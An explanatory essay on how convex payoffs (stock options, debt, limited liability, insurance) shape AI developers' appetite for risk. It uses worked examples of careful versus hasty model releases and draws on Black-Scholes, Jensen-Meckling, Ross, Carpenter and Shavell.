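# Payoff convexity in AI developers' incentives and its effect on risk appetite

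## What a convex payoff is, and who holds one in an AI company

A payoff is convex when its holder gains more from a good outcome than they lose from an equally bad one. The holder's average payoff therefore rises as outcomes become more spread out, even if the outcomes are no better overall. Stock options have convex payoffs. So do shares in a company that could not pay for all the damage it might cause, and prizes that go entirely to whoever finishes first.

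Economists have asked since the 1970s whether arrangements like these push managers and owners to gamble. The question now applies to frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These companies pay their staff partly in equity and compete to release new models first, and much of the damage from a bad release would fall on people outside the company. If convex payoffs do make people seek risk, a lab might take gambles that its shareholders or the public would refuse.

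### The shape of a payoff

A payoff graph shows the eventual value of a company along the bottom and what one person receives from it up the side. The owner of a plain share has a linear payoff, which appears as a straight line because each extra dollar of company value adds the same amount. A call option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price, called the strike. Its holder buys only if the share ends up worth more than the strike, so the graph stays flat at zero until the share is worth more than the strike and then climbs.

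The option's bent line is convex. *Jensen's Inequality*, a page from an online probability course, explains that a graph is convex if the line segment joining any two of its points never falls below the graph. A lender's payoff is concave, which means it bends the other way. Once the company can repay its debt, the lender gains nothing from further success, but the lender loses whatever the company can't repay.

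Jensen's inequality connects the shape to risk. Write X for the uncertain value of the company, g for the rule that turns company value into somebody's payoff, and E for the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. For any convex g,

E[g(X)] ≥ g(E[X]).

For a convex payoff, the average payoff is at least as large as the payoff at the average outcome. The two are equal for a linear payoff, and the inequality reverses for a concave one.

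### A careful release and a hasty one

Suppose a lab has a new model and can release it carefully or hastily. The careful release makes the company worth 100 for certain. The hasty release makes it worth 180 if things go well and 10 if they go badly, with equal odds, for an average of 95.

The owner of a plain share prefers the careful release, which leaves the company worth 100, to the hasty one, which leaves it worth 95 on average. Someone holding a call option with a strike of 100 prefers the hasty release, even though it lowers the company's expected value by 5. Under the careful release the option is worth nothing, because it gives the right to pay 100 for something worth 100. Under the hasty release it pays 80 half the time and nothing the other half, an average of 40.

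| Claim | Careful release | Hasty, goes well | Hasty, goes badly | Hasty, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain share, no company debt | 100 | 180 | 10 | 95 |
| Call option, strike 100 | 0 | 80 | 0 | 40 |
| Call option, strike 20 | 80 | 160 | 0 | 80 |
| Loan of 60 to the company | 60 | 60 | 10 | 35 |
| Share in a company that owes 60 | 40 | 120 | 0 | 60 |

The option holder's preference depends on the strike. At a strike of 20 they are indifferent between the two releases, and at any lower strike they prefer the same release as the shareholder. Options granted when the company was worth very little have a low strike, so an employee with such options holds something close to a share.

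Debt makes the payoff on shares convex too. If the company owes 60, its shareholders expect 40 from care and 60 from haste, while the lender expects to lose from the gamble. Under limited liability, shareholders can lose no more than they invested, so their payoff cannot fall below zero and is the same as that of an option holder with a strike price of 60. Economists call the pull towards riskier projects at the creditors' expense risk-shifting.

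The hasty release has more spread-out outcomes than the careful one, and a lower average. Replacing the certain 100 with equal odds of 185 and 15 changes only the spread, since the average is still 100. This is called a mean-preserving spread, and it raises the average payoff of the option with a strike of 100 from 0 to 42.5. Subtracting 5 from both outcomes then gives the hasty release's 180 and 10. This lowers the shareholder's average payoff by 5 but the option holder's by only 2.5.

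### Why variance is only a rough guide

Convex payoffs roughly reward variance, the usual statistical measure of spread, but describing them this way can mislead. *Increasing Risk* (Rothschild and Stiglitz, 1970) compares four definitions of what makes one uncertain quantity riskier than another with the same average: it equals the other plus random noise, it has more weight in its tails, everyone who dislikes risk would prefer the other, or it has higher variance. The first three definitions give the same ranking, while variance gives a different one.

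*When Does Extra Risk Strictly Increase an Option's Value?* (Rasmusen, 2007) gives an example in which raising an asset's variance lowers the value of an option on it. The asset is worth 7 with a probability of 80% and 12 with a probability of 20%, so a call option with a strike price of 11 pays 0.2 on average. If the asset is instead worth 10 with a probability of 80% and nothing otherwise, its average value stays at 8 and its variance rises from 4 to 16, but the option is worthless because the asset is never worth more than 11.

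What does hold is a theorem of the economist Robert Merton, which Rasmusen restates: a mean-preserving spread never lowers the value of a call option, taken as its average payoff. It may leave that value unchanged. If a share trades at $40 and the strike is $50, new uncertainty about whether the share will end at $12 or $47 does nothing for the option holder. (Market prices are a further matter. Jagannathan (1984), in *Call Options and the Risk of Underlying Securities*, showed by example that a riskier share need not carry a higher-priced option.)

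For an AI lab, this narrows the concern to risks that come with a chance of greater success. An option makes its holder willing to accept extra ways of failing in exchange for that chance, but gives no reason to welcome them otherwise. A faster route to a much more capable model is one such gamble.

### Who holds what

Several groups decide what a lab builds and releases, or influence the decision, and their claims on the company differ.

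- Founders mostly hold plain shares, so their payoff is close to linear. At Anthropic, Gerut (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly*, counted at least 231 million shares for each founder against about 2.2 million options ready to use.
- Directors usually receive fees and some equity, though some have no financial stake at all.
- Investors hold ordinary shares, or else preferred shares and convertible notes. These typically let the holder claim a fixed sum or switch into ordinary shares, whichever is worth more, which is a convex arrangement.
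- Lenders hold a concave claim and have most to fear from a gamble.
- Researchers and engineers draw a salary and receive options or restricted stock units, which are promises of shares to those who stay long enough. The units follow the share price in a straight line. Options bend.
- Safety evaluators on the staff tend to receive the same mix as their colleagues. Those outside the company may have no claim on it.

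There are exceptions. Gerut also reports that SpaceX gave Elon Musk restricted shares that depend on market-value milestones. An award that pays nothing below a target is convex around that target. Sam Altman runs OpenAI but has no equity in it, according to *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second* (Dina, 2026).

A person's voting power in a company can also differ from their financial stake. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its public share sale, describes a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company but can generally elect most of the board. The trust's shares carry no economic rights, and neither does the single share through which the founders control 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, though the founders also have very large holdings of their own. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, points out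 that founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Because the shares that carry votes may carry no payoff, working out what a lab's decision-makers stand to gain requires looking at all of each person's financial claims on the company.

Convexity is easily confused with an ordinary conflict of interest, as the case of safety evaluators shows. *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity*, a September 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, objects that nearly all AI company staff receive much of their pay in equity, including those who judge whether a model is safe to release. Equity would probably lose value if the company stopped releasing models, so an evaluator who raises the alarm risks a large personal loss. This serious objection applies equally to plain shares, whose payoff is a straight line. It concerns how much the evaluator's wealth depends on the company's success, whereas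 convexity concerns whether the evaluator would gain from a wider spread of outcomes. In the example above, an evaluator with plain shares would favor the careful option. Cash pay removes both problems, as does independence from the company. METR, for example, is a nonprofit that tests frontier models. It is funded by donations and takes no money from AI companies, though it uses large amounts of free model access from them.

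### Taste, payoff and the business itself

When a company does something risky, people often say that it has a large appetite for risk. The phrase covers three different things.

A person's taste for risk, the shape of their payoff, and the riskiness of what the company does are three separate things. Economists describe taste for risk by how much satisfaction each extra dollar brings. In the definition that Rothschild and Stiglitz use, a person is risk-averse if satisfaction is a concave function of money, so a second million dollars adds less satisfaction than the first. The shape of the payoff is set by the rule in the person's contract that turns company value into dollars. The riskiness of what the company does is how widely the company's possible values are spread.

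Payoffs, taste for risk and beliefs about the odds can point in different directions. A timid researcher with options at a strike of 100 may favour the hasty release because the careful one pays nothing, though it is hard to say how far the timidity offsets the option. A gambler with plain shares might also choose haste because he enjoys risk, and a cautious founder might choose it because he wrongly believes that the odds of success are nine in ten. An outside observer would see the same choice in all three cases. A lab may also be a risky business under any pay scheme, because nobody knows in advance what a large training run will produce. A risky decision by an AI company is therefore weak evidence that convex pay caused it. To show cause, a study has to change the payoff while holding taste, beliefs and the available projects constant.

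### Commercial risk and external harm

The 180 and the 10 in the example are both values of the company. The chance of ending up with 10 is a commercial risk, which the owners bear. External harm is loss that falls on people other than the company, its owners and its staff, such as the customer of a hacked bank or the target of a fabricated sexual image.

Suppose that the hasty release, when it goes badly, also does 60 of damage to outsiders, or 30 on average. Counting everyone, the hasty release is now worth 65 and the careful one 100. The figures in the table stay the same, because none of the people in it bears any of that damage.

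Now suppose also that a rival is close behind, and that the delay for testing lowers the value of the careful release to 90. An owner of ordinary shares then prefers the hasty release, which is worth 95 to them. Society still does much better with the careful release, at 90 versus 65. Because this version involves no options or debt, making everyone's pay linear would not change the choice, so reforming stock options cannot fully address harm that the company does not pay for.

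The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review, describes a typical market failure in which much of the potential harm from AI falls on third parties, and companies have less reason to prevent harm that is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Firms that spend heavily on precautions may also fall behind faster competitors.

An AI company's owners bear some of the harm it causes to others. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) says this can happen through lost revenue, damaged reputation, lawsuits and regulatory penalties. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds little evidence that the major AI developers are judgment-proof, that is, unable to pay the damages they could cause. It adds that one disaster like the Three Mile Island nuclear accident could devastate the whole sector. Much of the damage would fall on the responsible company's rivals,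 which weakens each firm's own reason to prevent such a disaster. The paper also considers it unlikely that developers would have to pay, under current liability rules, for various harms that arise from many AI systems interacting, because causation is so hard to establish. How much of the external harm returns to owners is unsettled, and it determines how far the risks a company chooses to take differ from those that would be best for the public.

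The 272 experts surveyed for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) put primary responsibility for most AI risks on developers and on governments and other rule-makers. The study lists regulation, liability and mandatory insurance among the tools that could make developers bear costs that now fall on others.

### The case for taking risks

Variance can be useful in research, where most ideas yield little and a few yield enough to make up for the rest. Suppose a lab can use only the best of ten ideas. If each is worth 10 for certain, the best is worth 10. If each has a one-in-ten chance of being worth 100 and is otherwise worth nothing, the average idea is still worth 10, but the best of the ten is worth about 65 on average. Because the lab can try them all and drop the failures, research has the payoff of an option. Rasmusen cites a 1979 model by the economist Martin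 Weitzman in which, for the same reason, searching becomes more valuable as uncertainty grows.

Shareholders may want more risk too. An executive whose wealth and career depend on one company has reason to be more cautious than investors who own shares in many, and Chicago Booth Review (2014) reports the view that boards can use options to make such executives bolder. The public may sometimes want more risk as well. In the model of AI competition in *Both eyes open* (2023), society probably prefers companies to take risks when the danger is low and the gain in speed is large. When the danger is high and the gain in speed is small, companies are more likely to take risks that society would prefer they avoid.

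The example of the ten ideas assumes that a failure costs no more than the attempt. This holds for an experiment that stays inside the lab, where investors who agreed to the gamble pay for the wasted computing time. A released model that helps someone empty bank accounts or shut down a hospital network causes further losses. The lab can withdraw the model, but it can't undo those losses, which fall on people who had no share in the 180.

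## When options make their holders seek risk, and when they do not

In the release example, the shareholders of a lab that owes 60 get 40 from the careful release and expect 60 from the hasty one. *The Pricing of Options and Corporate Liabilities* (Black and Scholes, 1973), which gave finance its standard formula for pricing options, explains why. Most of the paper concerns the right to buy a single share, but near the end Black and Scholes observe that shareholders in an indebted company already hold an option to buy the company.

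### Shares as an option on the company

Suppose a company must repay its lenders a fixed sum in ten years. The shareholders can then repay the debt and keep the company, or default and hand it over. Black and Scholes describe the lenders as the real owners of the company's assets, who have given the shareholders an option to buy them back at a strike price equal to the debt. If interest is also due along the way, the shareholders hold an option on an option, since each payment buys them the right to make the next one. Merton (1973), in *On the pricing of corporate debt*, extended the idea to the interest rates that indebted companies pay.

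The effect of debt depends on its size. In the example, shareholders switch to the hasty release only when the company owes more than 20. An option is deep in the money when the asset is worth far more than the strike, and out of the money when it is worth less. Shareholders in a lab with small debts hold an option so deep in the money that they choose almost as if the lab owed nothing. When a lab is close to insolvency, its assets are worth about as much as the strike or less, and shareholders have a strong incentive to take risks.

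### What lenders can do about it

Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Agency costs and the theory of the firm*, ask how owners would use this option if nobody could stop them. They imagine an entrepreneur who invests $10,000 and asks to borrow $100 million. No lender would agree, because the entrepreneur would have a strong incentive to gamble on enormous but unlikely payoffs, keeping most of any gains and leaving the creditors with most of any losses.

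Their model gives an owner two projects that are worth the same on average, one safer than the other. The owner promises the safe project, borrows on the terms that suit it, and then switches. Whatever the lenders lose, the owner gains. Jensen and Meckling next suppose that the risky project is also worth less in total, and find that switching can still pay:

shareholders' gain = lenders' loss − fall in the company's value.

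In the release example, the lender's payoff falls by 25, from 60 to an average of 35, and the company's value falls by 5, so the shareholders gain 20.

This assumes that the lender doesn't anticipate the hasty release. A lender who does will pay only 35 for a promise of 60. If the lab needs 60 in cash, it must promise to repay 110, which gives the lender equal odds of receiving 110 or 10, an average of 60. The larger debt makes the hasty release the only one worth anything to shareholders, who get 35 on average from it and nothing from a careful release.

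The lender now breaks even, but the owners have 35 instead of the 40 they could have had by borrowing at 60 and binding themselves to the careful release. Jensen and Meckling conclude that because owners bear this loss themselves, they will pay for a credible promise if it costs less than the value it saves. Here they would pay up to 5.

Such promises are usually written as covenants, conditions in the loan contract that restrict things like dividends and further borrowing. Jensen and Meckling doubt that covenants can protect lenders completely. To do so, the contract would have to cover most of what the company does, including how risky its projects may be, and the lenders would end up more or less running it. An AI lab's lenders could easily cap its borrowing, but they would find it much harder to specify in advance how long the lab must test a model that does not exist yet.

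Debt can also make owners invest too little. Jensen and Meckling credit Stewart Myers with showing that an indebted company may turn down a worthwhile investment because the benefit would go to its lenders. Shareholders may refuse safety spending for the same reason. Suppose the lab that owes 60 has chosen the hasty release, and its shareholders could pay 3 for a precaution that raises the company's value in the bad outcome from 10 to 30. The precaution adds 10 to the company's average value, but all of that goes to the lender, so the shareholders refuse.

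This reasoning concerns owners who care only about the average value of their shares. Jensen and Meckling note that managers whose skills suit one company, or who would struggle to find another job, have some reason to avoid bankruptcy even when shareholders would do better by risking it.

### Traders can hedge and employees cannot

Black and Scholes could price an option without knowing anyone's taste for risk, because a trader can cancel the risk of holding it. In their illustration, a trader buys one share at $15 and sells two options on it at $5 each. If the share rises to $20, the trader makes $5 on the share and loses $5.75 on the options. If it falls to $10, the trader loses $5 on the share and makes $4.25 on the options. The trader loses 75 cents either way, and can remove the risk altogether by adjusting the position continuously. Under their assumptions about how share prices move,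 greater volatility always raises the option's price, which rules out cases like Rasmusen's.

Employees generally cannot sell their options or bet against their employer's shares, and both their savings and their careers depend on one company. Hall and Murphy (2000), in *Optimal Exercise Prices for Executive Stock Options*, followed the approach of Lambert, Larcker and Verrecchia (1991) to calculate how much cash a fairly risk-averse executive would accept in place of a ten-year option with a strike of $30. The amount depends heavily on how much of the executive's wealth is already in company stock.

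| Who values the option | Share price $30 | Share price $15 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside investor who can hedge | $16.55 | $4.95 |
| Executive with 33% of wealth in company stock | $15.01 | $3.93 |
| Executive with 50% | $10.65 | $2.48 |
| Executive with 66% | $7.49 | $1.58 |

An executive with half their wealth in the company therefore values the option at 64% of its market price when the strike equals the share price, and at 50% when the strike is twice the share price. Risk-averse people discount unlikely payouts heavily, and under Hall and Murphy's assumptions the option has an 80% chance of ending in the money at the lower strike and a 50% chance at the higher one.

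Option holders want more risk if their own valuation of the options rises with volatility, even if that valuation is low. Someone may dislike being paid with a gamble and still prefer, once they have it, that it be riskier. Heron and Lie (2016), in *Do stock options overcome managerial risk aversion?*, cite a model by Bettis, Bizjak and Lemmon in which raising volatility from 39% to 58% increased the option's value to the executive. Their own evidence on when executives cash in their options supports the same conclusion.

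### Ross's three effects

The economist Stephen Ross worked out in 2004 what determines whether an option makes a risk-averse person seek risk. Shue and Townsend (2013) explain in *Swinging for the Fences* that an option changes such a person's attitude to risk in three ways, only one of which reliably favours risk.

Write x for the company's value, f(x) for the wealth that the contract leaves the person with, and U for the satisfaction they get from wealth. Economists measure caution at a given level of wealth by A = −U″/U′, where one prime marks a slope and two primes mark how fast the slope changes. A is large where satisfaction bends sharply. A person under the contract judges company values by U(f(x)). Compared with someone who simply owns x, their caution changes by

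−f″(x)/f′(x) + [A(f(x)) − A(x)] + [f′(x) − 1] · A(f(x)).

- The convexity effect is −f″/f′. It is negative for a convex contract, so it makes the person bolder.
- The translation effect is A(f(x)) − A(x). The contract moves the person to a different level of wealth, where they may be more cautious or less. Most economists assume that people grow bolder as they grow richer.
- The magnification effect is [f′(x) − 1] · A(f(x)). The more a person's wealth moves with the company's value, the larger the swings they face, and a cautious person responds by wanting the company to swing less.

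Ross concluded from this that no convex contract makes every risk-averse person less risk-averse. Where pay still rises with the company's value x, and the contract leaves the person with wealth f(x) different from x, that person could be extremely cautious at f(x) and hardly cautious at all at x. For such a person, translation and magnification together outweigh the convexity effect, however sharply the contract bends. The result doesn't establish how many people are like this, but it shows that an option's convex payoff need not make its holder bolder, contrary to what popular accounts of executive pay often assume.

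An ordinary option's payoff bends only at the strike price. Far above the strike, the payoff rises in a straight line with the company's value, so the convexity effect disappears and the other two effects remain. Far below it, the payoff is flat, so small changes in the company's value do not affect what the holder receives.

### The two releases again

Suppose an employee has wealth of 10 outside the company, and their satisfaction is the natural logarithm of their total wealth, a standard way to describe moderate risk aversion. With one option at a strike of 100, the careful release leaves them with 10, for a satisfaction of ln 10 = 2.30. The hasty release leaves them with 90 or 10 at equal odds, for an average satisfaction of 3.40, so they prefer it.

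If the same person has an option with a strike of 5, the careful release leaves them with 105, for a log utility of 4.65. The hasty release leaves them with either 185 or 15, for an average log utility of 3.96, so they prefer the careful release by a wide margin.

| Strike | Average payoff, careful | Average payoff, hasty | Log satisfaction, careful | Log satisfaction, hasty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
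| 100 | 0 | 40 | 2.30 | 3.40 |
| 80 | 20 | 50 | 3.40 | 3.50 |
| 60 | 40 | 60 | 3.91 | 3.59 |
| 20 | 80 | 80 | 4.50 | 3.72 |
| 5 | 95 | 90 | 4.65 | 3.96 |

At a strike of 100, taste for risk makes no difference. The careful release pays nothing and the hasty one sometimes pays, so even the most risk-averse holder picks haste if they care only about money. At a strike of 5, even people who are indifferent to risk pick care, because it pays 95 and haste pays 90 on average. Risk aversion affects the decision at strikes between these extremes. A holder who looks only at the average switches to haste once the strike passes 20, while the employee with log satisfaction doesn't switch until about 76.

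The strike of 60 equals the indebted lab's debt. In that lab, investors with shares in many companies would vote for the hasty release, whereas an owner with only 10 to fall back on would vote for the careful one. The risk-shifting that Jensen and Meckling describe is therefore most likely where shareholders are diversified.

Wealth outside the company greatly lowers the strike at which the switch comes. It would come at about 48 if the employee had 100 in outside wealth, and at about 26 with 1,000. Staff who sell most of their equity and invest the proceeds elsewhere should therefore become more willing to take risks with the options they keep.

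The number of options works in the opposite direction. At a strike of 80, our employee with a single option narrowly prefers haste. With ten such options, the careful release leaves them with 210, while the hasty one gives them an equal chance of 1,010 or 10. The average log of their payoff is 5.35 with care and 4.61 with haste, so they now prefer care. A board that hands out more options to embolden its managers could make them more cautious.

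### Carpenter's manager

*Does Option Compensation Increase Managerial Risk Appetite?* (Carpenter, 2000) reaches a similar conclusion in a richer model. A risk-averse manager controls a pool of assets, holds a call option on it, and can change its volatility at any time. A manager given more options chooses lower volatility, and in some circumstances takes less risk with the option than when trading on their own account.

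The exception in Carpenter's model is when the assets have lost most of their value. As that value approaches zero, the volatility the manager chooses rises without limit. For example, a lab might be worth 10 after a failed release, while its manager holds options with a strike of 100. One last project has a 1% chance of making the lab worth 200 and will otherwise leave it worth nothing. Taking on the project cuts the lab's average value from 10 to 2 but raises the average payoff of the manager's options from 0 to 1.

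Hall and Murphy argue that options far out of the money give very weak incentives, which is consistent with the extreme gambling in Carpenter's model. A tiny reward is enough to justify a gamble when the manager has nothing to lose, but even a modest personal loss is enough to outweigh that reward. Real managers have salaries and reputations to lose, so such gambling is less likely in practice. Boards can also reprice the options by lowering the strike price, and Hall and Murphy report that companies come under pressure to do so when share prices fall.

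These results complicate the use of delta and vega, the usual measures of incentives. Delta is how much a person's wealth changes when the share price changes, and vega is how much it changes when the share price becomes more volatile. Shue and Townsend repeat a warning that vega takes no account of risk aversion. A high vega shows that a contract is convex, but it is weak evidence that the holder wants to take risks. Delta has a similar limitation. In a model by Nohel and Todd, managers of identical firms with nearly identical deltas may invest very differently because they differ in risk aversion and in how their wealth is divided.

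### What this predicts for the staff of an AI company

Early employees of a successful lab hold options with strikes close to zero, and the options may be most of what they own. The theory predicts that they will be cautious about the share price, perhaps more so than shareholders would like. The employee with a strike of 5 would turn down the hasty release even if its good outcome were worth 250, although the release would then be worth 130 on average and the careful one only 100. They would accept the hasty release only if its good outcome reached 730. Waiting periods add to this caution. Brisley (2004), in *Executive Stock Options*, points out that options can be deep in the money long before managers are allowed to exercise them, and that this may make managers more risk-averse when choosing projects.

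Someone who joined last month with options at today's valuation is in the opposite position. Their strike is 100, so the careful release gives them nothing. A newcomer with restricted stock units instead has a linear payoff and, if risk-averse, tends to prefer the careful release from the first day.

Awards tied to a distant target resemble the newcomer's options. A person whose only holding is an award that pays 50 if the company passes a value of 150 will prefer the hasty release. The same award has much less influence on someone already rich in old equity. It would have to pay more than 550, instead of 50, before the employee with the strike of 5 preferred haste. A founder with a huge block of plain shares and an ambitious milestone grant may therefore be quite cautious, which nobody could tell from the grant alone.

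The incentive to take risks also changes with the company's value, even if contracts stay the same. If the company triples in value, a recent hire has options deep in the money and a lot to lose. If it then loses most of that value, everyone hired near the peak holds options far out of the money. On this theory, a lab's staff are most likely to gamble after a steep fall in its share price and least likely to after a long rise.

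Shue and Townsend note that options may have no effect on people who can fully hedge them, or on people whose decisions others already monitor closely.

### Harm that does not reach the share price

The cautious employee is protecting their own wealth, which depends on the value of the company. Suppose a release would raise the lab's value from 100 to 103 but carry a one-in-ten chance of doing 60 of damage to outsiders. The average damage is 6, so the release would reduce the total value to everyone from 100 to an average of 97, and the lab should hold it back. If none of the damage falls on the company, the employee with the strike price of 5 still supports the release, because it makes them richer without putting their own wealth at risk.

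If the company bears some of the damage through lawsuits or lost customers, a plain shareholder who looks only at averages would oppose the release once the company's share exceeded 30 of the 60, and the cautious employee would oppose it at about 27. In this example, outsiders' protection depends almost entirely on how much of the damage the company has to pay for, and an employee's large holding of old options adds only slightly to it. Timing also matters, because an employee who sells their shares before the harm is discovered loses nothing on them.

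Fear for the share price can even lead an employee to make the more harmful choice. Suppose a rival is close to releasing a similar model. If the lab waits, it has equal odds of being worth 150, if the rival stumbles, or 40, if it does not. If the lab releases now, it will be worth 90 for certain but do 20 of damage to outsiders. A plain shareholder would wait, since 95 on average is better than 90. The employee with the strike of 5 would have a certain wealth of 95 after a release now, or equal odds of 155 and 45 after waiting, and would release now to avoid the risk.

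## How limited liability and insurance change the care a company takes

The cautious employee in the last example opposes a harmful release only if the company has to pay for enough of the damage. Liability law is the main way to make it pay, since a court can order a company to compensate the people it has harmed. But a company can't pay more than it owns, and limited liability means its shareholders don't have to cover the rest.

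If a company with assets of 100 does harm of h to outsiders, its shareholders are left with 100 − h or nothing, whichever is more. This payoff is convex, like that of shareholders in an indebted company, but the losses the company can't cover fall on accident victims instead of lenders. A lender who expects the company to gamble can charge for the risk or refuse to lend. Someone whose bank account is emptied by a stranger's software had no chance to do either, so the owners do not pay for the gamble in advance.

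### Care when a company cannot pay

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, modeled the safety decisions of a company that could do more harm than it can pay for. The company chooses a level of care that costs x. An accident then happens with probability p(x), which falls as care rises, and does harm of h. The expected cost to society is

x + p(x)·h,

and the efficient level of care makes this sum as small as possible. Beyond that level, another dollar of care prevents less than a dollar of expected harm.

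Under strict liability, a company pays for every accident it causes, however careful it was. A company that can pay in full therefore faces the same sum as society and chooses the efficient level of care. If its assets y are smaller than h, an accident costs it only y. Assuming that it looks only at averages, it minimizes

x + p(x)·y.

A company with very low assets takes no care. It takes more care as its assets grow, but reaches the efficient level only when it can pay for the whole harm.

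Under a negligence rule, a company pays for harm only if its care fell short of a legal standard, which Shavell sets at the efficient level. A company that meets the standard owes nothing, whereas under strict liability the same care only makes a payment less likely. Negligence therefore gives a company with limited assets a stronger reason to take care.

The levels of care in the table come from an example in Shavell's *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (2002), in which an accident does harm of 100. The table adds the total that a company with assets of 40 would expect to spend on care and damages.

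| Care | Cost of care | Chance of accident | Cost to society | Cost to company, strict liability | Cost to company, negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 15% | 15 | 6 | 6 |
| Moderate | 3 | 10% | 13 | 7 | 3 |
| High | 6 | 8% | 14 | 9.2 | 6 |

Moderate care is best for society. The company takes moderate care under a negligence rule but no care under strict liability. It would need assets of 60 to choose moderate care under strict liability, but only 20 under negligence.

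These figures assume that spending on care doesn't reduce the assets that victims can claim, a simplification Shavell makes. If the company pays for care in cash, it would have lost that cash anyway if an accident bankrupted it, so care effectively costs it a little less. In the table, this lowers the strict-liability threshold from 60 to 54. The discount equals the chance of bankruptcy, so it almost disappears for rare disasters.

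But Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, found that negligence can produce less care than strict liability in more realistic models. Negligence also does little to discourage a company from entering a risky business in the first place. The company that takes moderate care still causes expected harm of 10 and pays for none of it. It would therefore sell a product that earned it 5 before the 3 it spends on care, even though society would lose 8.

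Courts applying a negligence rule must also determine what care was possible, which Shavell thinks is especially hard for research. A court would have to decide whether a line of safety research looked worthwhile at the time. A company may pass up an opportunity for such research if it believes no court will learn of it, and starting to investigate could create evidence that the opportunity existed. An AI lab deciding whether to search its own model for dangerous abilities faces the same perverse incentive not to investigate. Strict liability avoids this problem because the court does not have to judge the company's care.

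### A precaution against disaster

Suppose a lab with assets of 100 is about to release a model that has a 2% chance of causing external harm of 1,000. The lab can remove the danger with a precaution that costs 5. The precaution spares society an expected loss of 20 but saves the lab only 2, which is 2% of the 100 it could lose. The other 18 is expected harm for which nobody could collect damages. The lab skips the precaution because it costs more than the lab would save.

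The lab would take the precaution if victims could collect at least 250, because 2% of 250 is 5. This threshold is the same under strict liability and negligence, since the precaution removes the risk completely.

How much victims can collect depends on whether they can prove their case, as well as on the company's assets. A lab worth 1,000 that expects victims to succeed one time in ten also faces an expected payment of 2, and it would skip the precaution unless their chance of success reached one in four.

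The result in this example depends on the ratio of the lab's assets to the harm it could do, so a company with $1 trillion in assets is in the same position if it could do $10 trillion of damage. A disaster might also destroy much of a company's value before a court could award it to the victims.

Limited liability affects the kind of risk a company prefers as well as the amount. If the lab could choose between doing 20 of damage for certain and taking a 2% chance of doing 1,000, society would lose 20 on average either way. The lab would pay 20 for the certain damage but an average of only 2 for the gamble, because it can lose at most 100. It therefore prefers rare, enormous harms to frequent small ones.

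For the same reason, the lab has little interest in making a disaster less severe. Suppose another precaution, also costing 5, would limit the damage to 200 without making the accident less likely. It would save society 16 on average but save the lab nothing, because damage of 200 would still bankrupt the lab. The lab would take this precaution only if it had assets of at least 450. Dari Mattiacci (2003) stresses that the effect of limited assets depends largely on the kind of precaution. Shavell gives the example of a nuclear plant owner deciding whether to build an extra concrete shell around the reactor core. The shell would matter only in a catastrophe that cost far more than the owner could pay.

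Companies can make the problem worse by moving assets out of reach, for example into a holding company. The law can respond by holding a parent company liable for its subsidiary or by requiring a minimum level of assets. Shavell calls asset requirements undiscriminating. If a chemical plant's accidents could cost up to several million dollars but averaged only $100,000, a requirement to hold $2 million would exclude some owners who were able and willing to pay for the average harm.

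### What insurance restores and what it removes

Insurance can make the lab pay for harm beyond its own assets. Suppose the law requires cover for the full 1,000, and the insurer charges a risk-based premium equal to its expected payout. The premium is 20 if the lab skips the first precaution and zero if the lab takes it, so the lab now spends 5 on the precaution to save 20.

If the premium is instead 20 whatever the lab does, the precaution saves the lab nothing, whereas without insurance it would have saved 2. Economists call the drop in care that occurs when someone else bears the loss moral hazard.

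| Arrangement | Expected cost if the lab skips the precaution | Expected cost if it takes it |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance, assets of 100 | 2 | 5 |
| No insurance, assets of 300 | 6 | 5 |
| Full cover, risk-based premium | 20 | 5 |
| Full cover, flat premium of 20 | 20 | 25 |

The lab with assets of 300 takes the precaution when uninsured and stops once it has full cover at a flat premium. Compulsory insurance can therefore make a company less careful. In Shavell's example, a nuclear utility worth $200 million that has to carry a $1 billion policy may cut back on safety inspections or staff training if these wouldn't affect its premium or cover. In the model, compulsory full cover produces efficient care if insurers can observe what the company does, and no care if they cannot.

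Few companies in the lab's position would buy such a policy voluntarily. The lab expects to lose 2 without insurance and spends at least 5 with it. Shavell describes someone with assets of $30,000 who insures against a liability of $100,000. Seven-tenths of the premium pays for losses that person would never have had to bear. In the model, companies that consider only their average losses buy no cover unless they could pay for the whole harm themselves. Risk-averse companies buy it under strict liability, but only if their assets are large enough.

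The opposite policy is to ban liability insurance. The Soviet Union did this, apparently because it feared that insurance would weaken deterrence. In the example, a ban would keep the lab with assets of 300 careful but would not make the lab with assets of 100 more careful.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* lists several ways insurers can limit moral hazard, including deductibles, monitoring and conditions on cover. A deductible is the part of each loss that the policyholder pays. With a flat premium, the lab would take the precaution only if the deductible were at least 250, which is more than it owns. Deductibles work better for cheap precautions. If the precaution cost 1 instead of 5, a deductible of 50 would be enough.

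An insurer that monitors a lab can adjust the premium to the lab's behavior, but it must also know how much that behavior changes the risk. The lab will take the precaution only if the premium falls by at least 5, so the insurer must believe that the precaution lowers the chance of disaster by at least half a percentage point. That is hard to judge for a new technology with a short record of claims.

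An insurer can also refuse to pay if the lab skipped an agreed test, or exclude some kinds of harm from the policy. Either way, the lab is back to risking only its own 100, and the victims may go unpaid. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) note in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* that major insurers have been trying to exclude AI-related liabilities from corporate policies. Refusing to sell a policy is a much stronger threat if the law forbids release without one.

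### Guarantees and bailouts as free options

A put option is the right to sell something at a fixed price, so it pays more the further its value falls below that price. Merton (1977), in *An analytic derivation of the cost of deposit insurance and loan guarantees*, treated government guarantees as put options. The Kansas City Fed's *A Method for Estimating the Price of Stablecoin Insurance* explains that Merton showed the Black-Scholes formula for pricing options also gives the cost of insuring bank deposits.

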